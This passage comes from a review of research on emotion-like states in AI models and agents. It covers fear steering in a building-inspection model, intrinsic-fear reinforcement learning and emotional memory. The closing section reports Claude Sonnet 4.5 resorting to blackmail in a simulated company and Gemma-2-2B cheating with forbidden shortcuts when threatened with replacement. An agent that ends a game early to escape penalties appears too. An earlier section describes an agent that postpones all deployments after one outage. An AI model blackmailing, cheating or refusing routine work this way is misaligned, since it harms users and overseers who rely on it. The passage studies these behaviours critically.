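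Lee and colleagues also found that pushing the models' activations along the direction that predicted aggressive betting did not change the bets. They then built another direction by contrasting a model's activations when its bets were unusually risky for the circumstances with its activations when they were unusually safe. Adding this direction raised both models' bets more than adding random directions of the same size did, and removing it lowered them. This fits what Kocielnik and colleagues found with choice-based vectors.

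In Gemma, the betting direction also affected other games. It moved behaviour as predicted in seven of ten combinations of direction and game, one short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. This carry-over could reflect a general willingness to gamble, or something narrower, such as a tendency to write larger numbers, which would raise bets in any game that asks for an amount.

These experiments do not show that the signals are affect-like. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only for behaviour and make no claim about craving. They did not compare the betting direction with an emotion vector or check whether it responds to threats and setbacks outside gambling. Five of the six models wrote more about recovering losses when they could choose their bets, but such phrases can express either a plan or frustration.

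Even in people, riskier play after a loss may not depend on how they feel. In *Rich get richer and the poor get poorer*, 50 people either won or lost money in a rigged task before playing the Iowa Gambling Task. Those who had lost made riskier choices, but their reported positive or negative feelings did not explain the difference. The researchers caution that the sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect of feelings.

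A direct test of whether emotion-like states cause loss chasing would start with emotion vectors made from stories that never mention gambling. A frustration vector would be a plausible cause if it became more active after a loss than after an equally surprising win, and if its activity predicted the next bet better than the balance and any stated target did. Researchers could then suppress the vector just before the model chose its next bet. If the model bet less or stopped, and suppressing random directions did not have the same effect, that would be evidence that an emotion-like state influenced its betting.

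## Fear and the threshold for calling a building unsafe

After an earthquake, engineers label damaged buildings Green (inspected), Yellow (restricted use) or Red (unsafe). An AI system doing this job has to decide how serious the damage must look before it labels a building Red. Unlike a card player, it doesn't win or lose money after each choice. In the *FearCaut-Qwen* experiment, Zhou added a fear vector to a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text. The model then found 28 of 37 unsafe buildings instead of 10, but it also wrongly labelled 10 other buildings Red, up from none. The fear vector may have made the model better at recognising damage, or only lowered its threshold for calling a building unsafe. As in the weld example, signal detection theory can separate these two effects.

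### Better detection and a lower threshold

Suppose the model gives each building an internal score for how dangerous it looks. Unsafe buildings score 2 on average and the others score 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the model labels a building Red whenever it scores above 0.5, it catches 93% of the unsafe ones (its hit rate, H) and wrongly flags 31% of the others (its false-alarm rate, F). Raising the threshold to 1.5 lowers the false-alarm rate to 7%, but it also lowers the hit rate to 69%.

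Researchers usually can't observe the scores, so they work backwards from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0. With the threshold at 0.5, z(H) is 1.5 and z(F) is −0.5. This gives a d′ of 2, the distance between the two averages, and a c of −0.5, because the threshold lies 0.5 below their midpoint. A model with a lower c is more cautious, because it needs less evidence to call a building unsafe.

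Confusing the two measures can lead to the wrong remedy. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) reports that radiologists in the 1940s classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they used different thresholds. Sharper images would not have fixed the difference in thresholds.

### Adding fear to the inspector

Zhou uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, in a two-stage system. In the first stage, the model uses photographs of a building to write a structured report that rates six kinds of hazard, such as leaning or partial collapse. In the second, it is given this report with three similar past cases and some inspection rules, and labels the building Green, Yellow or Red. The test set has 65 buildings, of which 17 are Green, 11 Yellow and 37 Red. Zhou counts Red as unsafe and groups Green and Yellow together.

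Without steering, the model labelled only 10 buildings Red, all of them unsafe, so its hit rate was 10 ÷ 37 = 27.0% and its false-alarm rate was zero. Because z(0) is minus infinity, Zhou applies a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. H becomes 10.5 ÷ 38 = 0.276 and F becomes 0.5 ÷ 29 = 0.017, so z(H) is −0.594 and z(F) is −2.115. That gives d′ = 1.52 and c = 1.35. The model could tell unsafe buildings from others to some extent, but its threshold for labelling a building Red was very high.

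Zhou built the fear vector from photographs unrelated to earthquakes. Zhou took scenes that people had labelled by emotion and removed any that showed disasters, rubble, war or construction sites, which excluded 45% of the frightening images and 7% of the happy ones. The vector was the model's average activation for 211 frightening scenes minus its average for 211 neutral ones, at three late layers. Zhou chose the steering strength using other emotional images, because stronger steering ruined the model's ability to recognise emotions. Zhou fixed both the vector and the strength before applying them to the 65 buildings, in both stages.

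The table shows the results, with counts worked out from the published rates, d′ and c.

| Condition | Unsafe buildings found (of 37) | False alarms (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random vector added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| No steering, lower threshold | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |
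| No steering, correct reports supplied | 23 | 0 | 2.42 | 0.91 |

Adding the fear vector raised the hit rate from 27.0% to 75.7%. It lowered the decision criterion (c) by 1.515, making the model much more willing to call a building unsafe. It also lowered sensitivity (d′) by 0.493, so the model was no better at telling unsafe buildings from the rest. Subtracting the same vector stopped the model from labelling any building Red.

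The controls suggest that the vector's direction mattered, not only its size. With a random vector of the same size, the model found two more unsafe buildings than it did without steering, and with a happiness vector it found one more. Zhou tried only one random vector at this strength. With each of five others at twice the strength, the model found at most four more, compared with 23 for the fear vector at that strength.

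It is less clear that the vector represents fear. Zhou could not find a usable strength for a sadness vector, so the effect might come from unpleasantness in general. The vector could also represent something like "this scene looks dangerous", which frightening photographs have in common. That would be enough to produce more Red labels, and removing the images of rubble doesn't rule it out. Zhou also found 256 neurons that the model needs to recognise fear in photographs, but amplifying them or switching them off barely changed its labels for buildings.

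The last row shows the results when Zhou gave the model the data set's own reports in place of the ones it had written. The model found 13 more unsafe buildings and still raised no false alarms. Zhou argues that better recognition would not have fixed the model's reluctance, because c remained high, but it would have prevented about half of the misses. With fear, the model found five more unsafe buildings than it did with the correct reports, but it also raised 10 false alarms.

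### Whether fear made detection worse

The drop in d′ suggests that fear slightly impaired the model's ability to tell unsafe buildings from safe ones, but this may be an artefact. The baseline d′ of 1.52 depends heavily on the absence of false alarms. A single false alarm would have lowered it to 1.03, the same as with fear added. The fall in c would still have been about 1.27, so the evidence for a lower threshold is much stronger.

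The formula for d′ also assumes that scores vary equally in both groups. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that if they don't, d′ changes when the threshold moves, even though the overlap between the groups stays the same. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that this assumption failed in all the language models it tested. When a lower threshold raised z(F) by 1, z(H) rose by only 0.52 to 0.84. In Zhou's experiment, fear raised z(F) by 1.76 and z(H) by 1.27, a ratio of 0.72, which is within that range. A lower threshold alone could therefore account for the whole drop in d′.

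The table contains direct evidence of this problem. Zhou lowered the threshold on the unsteered model's own probabilities until the model labelled 38 buildings Red, as many as with fear added. Its d′ fell to 0.53, although moving a threshold cannot change how well the probabilities separate the buildings. With fear subtracted, the model labelled nothing Red, which gives no evidence about what it can distinguish. Its d′ of −0.11 comes entirely from the correction.

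### Fear changed the reports

Zhou also steered each stage separately. When Zhou added fear only while the model wrote its reports, the model found 17 more unsafe buildings, or 94% of the full effect. When Zhou added fear only while the model chose a label, given the original reports, cases and rules, the model found one more.

So the steered model wrote a different report, rather than applying a stricter standard to the same one. Signal detection theory can't distinguish these two changes, because making every building look more dangerous by the same amount has the same effect on hits and false alarms as lowering the threshold. The difference matters to an engineer who checks the model's label against its written evidence, because the steering has already altered that evidence.

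Adding the fear vector did more than make the model cautious. Average hazard ratings rose when Zhou added fear, but they rose almost as much when Zhou subtracted it, even though subtracting it had the opposite effect on the labels. Adding fear also changed what the model reported about the buildings themselves, such as whether they were timber or masonry. It named the same type of construction as before for only 27 of the 65 buildings, though some of that disagreement may come from formatting, since only about half of the reports followed the required format with or without steering.

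### What the extra warnings cost

Fear prevented 18 misses and caused 10 false alarms. If every miss costs the same and every false alarm costs the same, the trade is worthwhile when

18 × cost of a miss > 10 × cost of a false alarm

Fear improves an inspector's decisions whenever a miss is more than about 0.56 times as bad as a false alarm. People can die in a building that an inspector wrongly passes, while a false alarm usually means an unnecessary evacuation, so fear seems to be a clear improvement here.

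But the same reasoning can also justify closing every building. With fear added, the model still missed nine unsafe buildings and raised 10 false alarms. Labelling all 65 buildings Red would have produced no misses and 28 false alarms, which is better if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. On this test set, the model with fear added is therefore the best of the three policies only when a miss is between 0.56 and 2 times as bad as a false alarm.

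These limits depend on how common unsafe buildings are. They make up 57% of the test set, but the share might be far lower in an inspection of a whole city. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 buildings are unsafe and the model's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. With fear, the model would find about 49 more unsafe buildings and raise about 321 more false alarms. That would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were more than about 24 times as bad, closing every building would be better.

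Locke and Robinson give a formula for the best threshold, which in terms of costs is

best c = ln[(share not unsafe × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (share unsafe × cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

The table applies it to the unsteered model's d′ of 1.52.

| Share of buildings that are unsafe | Best c if both errors cost the same | Best c if a miss costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | −0.18 | −1.70 |
| 10% | 1.44 | −0.07 |

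The unsteered model's c of 1.35 would be nearly ideal in a city where 10% of buildings were unsafe and misses and false alarms were equally bad, though it looks far too high for the test set. The fearful model's −0.16 suits the test set if the two errors are equally bad, and it would suit that city if a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad and most buildings are unsafe, even the fearful model isn't cautious enough.

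A second inspection would make false alarms less harmful. Radiologists eventually learned to examine every X-ray with a low threshold and then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold. Similarly, if a fearful model only ranked buildings for an engineer to visit, a false alarm would lead to a wasted visit instead of a needless evacuation.

### Lowering the threshold without fear

A developer could get more warnings without an emotion vector by labelling a building Red whenever the model's probability for Red passes a lower cut-off. Zhou compared the two methods using macro-F1, which scores the model on Green, Yellow and Red separately and averages the three scores. The unsteered model scored 0.382, or 0.453 with the best cut-off. The model steered with fear scored 0.556. With the cut-off set to produce 38 Red labels, the score was 0.376. Zhou concludes that steering is better than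 adjusting the cut-off.

The fearful model's advantage is much smaller for the most important decision, which buildings to label Red. Each model labelled 38 buildings Red, and the fearful model was right about 28 of them, compared with about 25 for the model with the lower cut-off. That difference of three buildings accounts for only about 0.03 of the 0.18 gap in macro-F1. The rest comes from how the two methods divided the remaining 27 buildings between Green and Yellow, which a cut-off for Red does not control. Adding a second cut-off, between Green and Yellow, would have made the comparison fairer. Steering may still have an advantage, but a difference of three buildings out of 65 is too small to establish it. Zhou also acknowledges that only one of 24 comparisons of macro-F1 remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

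In other experiments, a simple adjustment usually worked as well as steering. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered models that had to decide whether to act, for example by calling a software tool. They derived their steering vectors from the models' own yes-or-no answers instead of from emotional material. On benchmarks where the answer was a particular word, they also tried adding a constant to that word's score. This did as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

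An instruction might be an even simpler way to move the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, varied the standing instructions given to 13 models that had to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The average c was 0.30 with instructions that stressed refusal and 0.55 with instructions that stressed answering, and the difference had the same direction in all 13 models. Effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. The shift of 0.25 in c is a sixth of what Zhou's fear vector produced, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Zhou did not test whether telling the model to label doubtful buildings Red would have been enough.

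### When one bias corrects another

Fear helped on this test set because the model had been flagging too few buildings. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern without using emotion. Training models to act more readily raised accuracy where a model had been too reluctant and mostly lowered it where a model had already been too ready to act. Steering five models towards action on five benchmarks lowered accuracy in 12 of the 25 model-benchmark combinations. When they used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of steering, accuracy fell in only one combination.

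The same model can need opposite corrections in different tasks. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 355 pairs of construction-site images that differed only in whether a worker stood near an excavator or well away from it. The model classified 85% of the near scenes as hazardous, but also 74% of the far ones. The formulas above give a d′ of about 0.37 and a c of about −0.83, compared with a c of 1.35 for the earthquake buildings. If fear lowered the threshold here too, the model would raise even more false alarms. An agent that inspected both would need more caution with the buildings and less with the construction sites, which a constant level of fear can't provide.

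The excavator experiment also suggests how steering a model's internal state could work better than a simple threshold. The model's internal activity distinguished near workers from far ones better than its answers did. Zhou trained a probe to read this information and steered the model away from "hazard" only when the probe indicated that the worker was far away. The model then correctly cleared 58% of the far scenes and caught 78% of the near ones. A simple threshold that caught as many near scenes cleared only 36% of the far ones. Steering every scene the same way did about as well as a simple threshold, so the improvement came from matching the steering to the scene. However, the probe was trained on edited images and did no better than chance on ordinary photographs.

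## Agents given an emotional memory or a fear signal

A fear signal learned from experience could rise only in situations that resemble earlier failures, unlike a constant level of fear. Researchers first built such signals for agents that play games or drive simulated cars, and Glover has since tried a related idea in a language model.

### Fear as a penalty during training

The early systems use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns which actions earn the most. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studied the deep Q-network, a common type of agent that tends to repeat disasters. If such an agent learns to stay away from a cliff, falls become rare in the experiences it trains on. Its estimates of what happens near the edge then become less accurate,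 and eventually it walks off again.

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the agent stores the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe, and it keeps the dangerous ones permanently. The prediction then lowers the value that the agent learns for an action:

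learned value = reward + best value available next − fear factor × predicted danger

In one test game, a player stands on a hill, earns up to one point per move for standing higher, and falls off if it climbs too far. Lipton and colleagues multiplied the predicted danger by a fear factor of 40, so a 3% danger subtracted 1.2 points, more than any single move could earn. Ordinary agents learned the game quickly but later ended up always walking uphill. The agents with intrinsic fear all stopped falling within 14 runs. Training an ordinary agent more often on its past falls didn't help, so the agent needed a warning before a fall as well as the memory of earlier ones.

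A fear signal has to come early enough for the agent to avoid the danger. In a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, some fear models predicted danger only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer save the pole. Lipton and colleagues got better results by treating the last 20 moves as dangerous.

They also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, it raised the score and reduced deaths. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary agent never scored in a few thousand games, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. But a fear penalty can improve results without making an agent safer. In Seaquest, the agent with intrinsic fear scored more but died about as often, perhaps because it had found a way to trade lives for points.

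Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends a share ε of its time in dangerous states, the penalty lowers the agent's average reward by at most the fear factor × ε. With a fear factor of 40, this guarantees nothing once ε reaches 2.5%, because the possible loss is then the whole reward. That is a concern in the hill game, where the most rewarding places are next to the drop.

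### A reward based on drivers' pulses

An agent with intrinsic fear has to experience some catastrophes before it can predict them. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) instead derived a warning signal from people's pulses. Four drivers each spent about 20 minutes steering a simulated car through a maze while a finger sensor recorded their pulse. Fear draws blood away from the skin, which makes the pulse wave smaller, often before a collision. McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict the size of the wave from the driver's view, on a scale from 0 (most stressed) to 1. Its typical error on new footage was between 0.10 and 0.19.

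They then trained a driving agent on a mixture of two rewards:

combined reward = w × task reward + (1 − w) × predicted pulse size

Suppose driving fast earns a task reward of 0.8 with a predicted pulse size of 0.3, and driving slowly earns 0.5 with a pulse size of 0.7. If w is 1, only the task reward counts and fast driving is better. If w is 0.25, fast driving scores 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.425 and slow driving scores 0.65, so slow driving is better.

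The agent's three tasks were to keep its speed up, travel far from its starting point, and reach a goal. A collision ended the attempt and lost the agent 10 points. On average over ten training runs, agents with a mixed reward learned all three tasks faster than agents with either reward alone, and values of w around 0.25 worked best. With w at 0, the agent stayed safe by barely moving. In the speed task, starting with only the pulse reward and quickly phasing it out kept the car on the road longer than a fixed mixture.

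The pulse reward also worked better than a simple reward for keeping away from walls, so the network had probably learned more than distance. But a better hand-made measure, such as one combining distance and speed, might have worked as well as the pulse reward. The experiment shows that early warnings help an agent learn, but it doesn't show that the warnings have to come from a body.

Neither design is quite a somatic marker. Intrinsic fear comes from the agent's own outcomes and is specific to particular situations, but it acts only while the agent is learning values. After training, the agent can choose without using the fear network. In the driving experiment, the warnings came from people's reactions, not from the agent's own outcomes.

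### Fear as a reason to ask for help

In *Play with Emotion* (2022), Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues gave game-playing agents rewards based on human arousal, and they report that the agents explored and performed better. They say this validates Damasio's hypothesis in games. That claim seems too strong, because an extra reward can help an agent explore without warning it about any particular option.

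The most developed version of a fear signal is a driving system called SAGE, which Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, describe. It uses fear at the moment of choice as well as in training. Several networks predict what will happen next, and SAGE calculates

fear = β × predicted chance of a violation + (1 − β) × uncertainty

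where β sets the balance between the two. When fear passes a threshold, an expert takes over, and the agent later learns from what the expert did. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another trained agent. The threshold falls when the networks have recently predicted badly. For example, a fear of 0.4 might lead to a takeover on an unfamiliar road, where the threshold is 0.3, but not on a familiar one, where it is 0.6.

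Hu and colleagues tested the trained agent on 100 driving scenes, using the recorded traffic and versions in which other vehicles behaved dangerously. In the dangerous versions, the agent collided in 13.2% of attempts, compared with 29.0% for a fear-inspired method from 2023 and 43.8% for a standard agent. Its average speed was only about 5% below the standard agent's, so it did not avoid collisions by driving very slowly.

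SAGE also learns from an expert, which may explain much of its lead. The tests on a small wheeled robot are a fairer comparison, because one of the other methods also learned from expert corrections. SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials, compared with 70 for that method and 47 for the standard agent. The fear signal therefore probably helps, though the methods differ in other ways too.

Hu and colleagues warn that the signal may be wrong when sensors fail or a scene is very unusual, which is when the agent most needs it. The uncertainty formula may be another weakness, because it averages the spread that each network predicts. That average usually measures how noisy the outcome is rather than how little the networks know, so a busy but harmless street could raise the fear signal. Even then, the agent would ask for help rather than refuse to drive.

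### An emotional memory for a language model

Glover gave a language model something closer to a remembered feeling, using Gemma 3 1B, which is small enough to run on a home computer. Glover split the model's activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, then looked for features that responded strongly to eight emotional texts, on subjects such as grief and betrayal, but hardly at all to eight factual ones. At layer 22, near the end of the network, 310 features fit this pattern. Some of them may respond to personal storytelling rather than emotion, since the factual texts were plain descriptions of topics such as cooking and scheduling.

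The memory has one part from layer 7, which records what kind of situation the model is reading about, and one from layer 22, which records the model's emotional response. When a new situation resembles a stored one at layer 7, the system adds the stored response, or "echo", to the activations at layer 22 while the model writes.

Glover compares two situations by listing the features unusually active in each, then dividing the number of shared features by the square root of the product of the two totals. If one situation has 40 such features, the other has 90, and they share 30, the similarity is 30 ÷ √(40 × 90) = 0.5. This method matched situations correctly in 19 of 20 tests, but did poorly at telling apart two scenes of the same kind, such as two different warehouses.

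To build an echo, Glover keeps the 50 features that differ most from their average over all stored experiences. Without this step, every echo produced much the same text. The description of the step mentions only the 310 emotional features, but the formula covers all 16,384, so an echo of a warehouse robbery could contain features for warehouses or crime as well as for fear.

Glover compared four conditions:

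- no memory
- a factual label, which is a sentence or two in the prompt about what happened before
- the echo alone
- the label and the echo together.

An agent given only the label is meant to resemble Damasio's patients, who knew which decks were bad but lacked the bodily signal, while an agent given both the label and a signal is meant to resemble a healthy person.

### Threatening stories and good choices

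In the first experiment, the stored memories were of three bad experiences in an abandoned warehouse district (a robbery, a dog bite and a fall through a rotten floor) and three pleasant ones in a sunny market. The model then continued stories set in seven new places. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not told the condition, rated how threatening each continuation was on a scale from 1 to 10.

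For a quiet residential street after dark, the average rating was 3.45 with no memory, 4.88 with the echo, 6.60 with the label and 7.33 with both. In the sunny market, the echo instead lowered the rating, from 2.45 to 1.80, and the label lowered it further, to 1.15.

In the second experiment, Gemma had to choose between two paths. Earlier travellers on the blue path had suffered injuries and delays, while those on the red path had arrived safely. Gemma tended to prefer blue and whichever path was presented first, so Glover ran 20 trials in each order, or 40 per condition. The slope in the table is the rise in threat rating for each step closer to the warehouse memories. The results with the red path first can be calculated from the totals.

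| What the model had | Slope of threat ratings | Good choices | Blue path first | Red path first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.56 | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Factual label | 1.20 | 52% | 10% | 95% |
| Echo | 0.80 | 22% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Label and echo | 1.13 | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Glover concludes that the echo strengthens knowledge but does not replace it. The echo alone made the stories fit the situation better (p = 0.011) but barely changed choices. Combined with the label, it raised good choices from 52% to 80% (p < 0.01). On this account, the echo signals that something is wrong without identifying the bad path, and an agent given only the label can identify that path but often fails to act on the information.

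Splitting the results by which path came first casts doubt on the second half of that account. With only the label, the model took the first path in 37 of 40 trials. This looks more like a small model picking the first option than like a patient who knows better. Adding the echo to the label helped only when the blue path came first. When the red path came first, the label alone did slightly better than the two together.

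The echo may therefore have weakened the model's tendency to choose the first path, so that the label had more effect. That would also explain why the echo did nothing by itself, since the model would still have tended to choose blue. Any disturbance of the right size might have the same effect. Glover did not try a random vector, so the experiment can't rule this out.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears. To show that the echo helps more with the label than without it, the test should compare the gain with the label (about 28 percentage points) to the gain without it (about 2). Glover tests only the gain with the label. If we pool the two orders, the p-value for the difference between the gains is about 0.07, although analyzing the orders separately might give a lower one.

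The echo also had to be very strong to affect choices. At 5% of the size of a typical activation, it changed the stories but not the choices. Glover tried a range of strengths and settled on 20%, where good choices became much more common. Choosing the strength on the same task used to measure the effect tends to exaggerate it. At 20%, about half of the responses turned into unrelated stories, and the results count only valid answers. If the responses that turned into stories contained no usable choice, the model with both kinds of memory chose well in only about 40% of attempts.

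### How close the echo comes to a somatic marker

The echo clearly meets one of the four conditions for a machine somatic marker, because the system automatically brings the state back before the outcome is known.

The echo only partly meets the condition that the agent learn the state from outcomes. It comes from the model's own response to an experience, which is an advance on a fear vector that a researcher builds from unrelated stories. But the model only read a description of the outcomes. It never took a path, won or lost anything, or had to work out from mixed results which path was better, all of which a player of the Iowa Gambling Task has to do.

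The echo does not meet the condition that the state be specific to an option. The system adds it at every token, so it affects the blue path and the red path equally, and only the label shows which one to avoid. This may be why the echo did not help without the label. Glover could test this by adding the echo only to the words that describe the blue path, as Sofroniew and colleagues did when they steered a model's preference for one of two activities. If the model then avoided the blue path without a label, the echo would be acting much more like a marker.

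The last condition is that the state affects the choice. The evidence for this is only suggestive because there was no random-direction control. The evidence that the echo is affect-like is stronger, because fear, hope, love and joy echoes led to recognisably different stories from the same prompts. Even so, the right emotion would not prove that the model had recalled the right event. *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?* (2026) points out that different episodes can share the same emotion, so researchers need to test for the emotion and the event separately.

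### When one bad experience spreads

Glover describes several ways an emotional memory could go wrong. A user could stage upsetting scenes to make an agent distrustful. A few unrepresentative encounters could leave it wary of a whole group of people. The most basic danger is that a single bad experience produces general avoidance, as in a phobia.

Suppose an agent with an emotional memory deploys code for an online shop. Each deployment is worth $1,000, and one in 500 causes a $50,000 outage, an average cost of $100 per deployment. A change to the database takes the site down. The next deployment only corrects a spelling mistake, but it starts with the same commands, which trigger the emotional memory of the outage, and the agent postpones it. A week later it postpones a security patch. Even if the true risk had doubled, each deployment would still be worth $800 on average after outage costs.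 But because the agent has stopped deploying, it never has the uneventful deployments that could weaken the memory's effect.

Glover's matching method would be prone to this mistake, because it has trouble with scenes of the same kind. Glover also hasn't shown that echoes fade after safe experiences, and recommends that any real system be able to weaken or delete them.

A much simpler agent shows how avoidance can sustain itself. In *Biomimetic Synthetic Somatic Markers in the Pixelverse*, Lima and Martinho (2026) used a grid of nine cells that switch on and off at random. A grid with three or fewer cells on counts as good. The agent keeps a score, or marker, for each pattern it meets. It adds 0.1 after a good result, subtracts 0.1 after a bad one, and restarts the grid if the score falls below −0.5. The markers come from outcomes, but a restart always counts as a bad result, so once the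 agent starts avoiding a pattern, that pattern's score can only fall.

Lima and Martinho report that the agent spent 26% of its time in good states, more than the agents they compared it with. However, 130 of the 512 possible grids (25.4%) are good, so an agent that ignored its markers and never restarted would do about as well. Lima and Martinho acknowledge that at some settings the agent restarts too often or gets stuck among low-scoring patterns.

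In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that had to reach a goal without stepping into a street, which would end the game. The agent's fear signal was a penalty it received whenever its last few moves resembled 38 recorded examples of walking towards danger. Sanchez and colleagues varied how close the resemblance had to be. They say that a low threshold, where even a loose resemblance brings a penalty, "traumatizes" the agent, and they compare the result to an anxiety disorder.

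The results give that comparison little support. Out of a possible 150 steps, games lasted an average of 129 with the low threshold, 135 with a middle one and 108 with a high one. The most easily frightened agent therefore did not survive longest. None of the agents did the task well. Their average reward was 0.001 or less, compared with 0.77 for a method that started from a good policy.

Another version of the fear signal shows that constant fear can make an agent less safe. It penalised single views that looked dangerous, and in practice gave a small penalty at almost every step. Games lasted only 61 steps with this signal, compared with 115 with no fear signal. Because longer games brought more penalties, the best policy was to end the game early by walking into the street.

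### Overgeneralising without emotion

An agent can also give too much weight to one failure when its memory contains only text. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models a choice between two tools for a routine job. A log of at least 180 runs per tool showed that the better one worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In the key test, the better tool had just failed by chance. The models then picked the worse tool in 0.4% of cases when their memory held an irrelevant note, and in 11.6% when it held a lesson that the same model had written about the failure.

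The effect was much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, showed the effect clearly, while three Claude models and two GPT models showed little or none. When writers received the same instructions for successes and failures, with an explicit option to say that nothing needed to change, the rate fell to 3.1%.

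Written memories can also make an agent less cautious. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent it doesn't need to check with them about one task, which the agent may record as a rule never to ask for confirmation before acting. The scope of the lesson seems to matter most. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that broad, vague lessons did more harm on related tasks than specific ones did. An echo has no stated scope, so it is harder to check than a written lesson.

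Emotional memory could also bias an agent's decisions by affecting which memories it recalls. *PsychoAgent* (2026) describes an agent that finds memories related to the current situation and then ranks them by emotional importance. If the shop's agent recalled five past deployments this way, it might see its only outage first, then four near misses, and none of the hundreds of deployments that went smoothly.

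One remedy is to store records of what happened instead of lessons drawn from it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, found that mistaken lessons can lead to more mistaken lessons, because they shape the agent's actions and the agent then learns from those actions. Their system keeps records of past attempts, works out guidance for each task when it needs any, and discards the guidance afterwards. In all nine combinations of three models and three sets of tasks, it succeeded more often than a system that stored lessons. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on a set of science tasks, for example, it succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 34% for the system that stored lessons.

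An emotional memory could work the same way. The shop's agent would keep a record of every deployment, including the uneventful ones, instead of a single lingering fear from the outage. It would set its level of fear for each new change by how often similar changes had failed, so it would have almost no fear of a spelling correction but still some of another database change.

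## Agents under pressure and in real use

An agent can also enter an affect-like state without any emotional memory, for example when its tests keep failing or a message warns that the developers will replace it. Such a state would be integral affect, because the task itself causes it. The risky decision is then often whether to take a shortcut that the user has forbidden. The shortcut may achieve the agent's goal, or it may go wrong and harm the user. Even when it succeeds, taking it is a worse decision judged by what the user wants.

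### Desperation, calm and cheating

In Anthropic's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes resorted to blackmail in a simulated company. According to Goldenberg and Gross, steering the model towards desperation and away from calm raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and steering it the opposite way lowered the rate to 0%. Desperation and calm changed together, so it's unclear from these figures which of them mattered. Goldenberg and Gross also don't report the effect of a random vector of the same size. Still, the effect of steering is very large, and it involves serious misconduct by a far more capable model than the small ones in the lottery experiments.

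*Emotion steering moves cheat* seems to show the reverse in a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected this 2026 post under its rule against AI-assisted writing. In the prompt, the model had failed seven times to repair a program and would lose its role if the eighth attempt failed. The task was impossible, but a shortcut could make it look finished. The post also reports tests of two other shortcuts. The table shows how often the model cheated at the strongest steering, with about 50 answers per condition.

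| Shortcut | No steering | Towards calm | Towards calm and confidence | Away from calm and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Second | 46% | 13% | 8% | 0% |
| Third | 56% | 55% | 43% | Not reported |

Only the results for the first shortcut show that calm and confidence encouraged cheating. With the second shortcut, steering in either direction reduced cheating, as a general disturbance to the model might. None of the post's seven conditions used a random vector.

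The rise from 26% to 44% is also weak evidence. With 50 answers per condition, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. An AI judge decided which answers counted as cheating, and different judges disagreed. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged a separate batch of answers for the first shortcut, the cheating rate fell from 80% without steering to 53% with calm and confidence added. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same answers, the rate rose from 33% to 57%.

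The fall to 4% is less likely to be due to chance, but it may not mean the model became more honest. An answer counted as cheating only if the model committed to the shortcut, so a model that became too hesitant to commit to anything would also have had a low cheating rate.

If the difference from Claude is real, it may be because the two experiments steered along different emotional directions. Calm alone hardly changed the rate for the first shortcut, so the rise depended on adding confidence. Steering away from both probably produces something like anxiety, which may hold an agent back from a dubious act, whereas desperation may push it to try anything. However, the calm and confidence vectors pointed in nearly the same direction (their cosine similarity was 0.88, where 1 means the same direction), so both may mainly represent pleasantness. Adding both at full strength would then be almost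 the same as doubling the strength of one.

The prompt also didn't make clear when the model was allowed to use the shortcut, so a confident model might have been readier to assume it had permission. The same post tested a non-emotional vector, derived from stories about agents taking authorised and unauthorised actions and built to be at right angles to the calm vector. In one version of the third scenario, the model cheated 65% of the time without steering, 20% when steered one way along this vector and 72% when steered the other way. These results support the idea that an emotion vector could change how often the model cheats by making a shortcut seem permitted.

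Model size is another possible reason. Gemma-2-2B may simply be easy to disturb, as the small models in Lin and colleagues' games were.

### When the task itself is going badly

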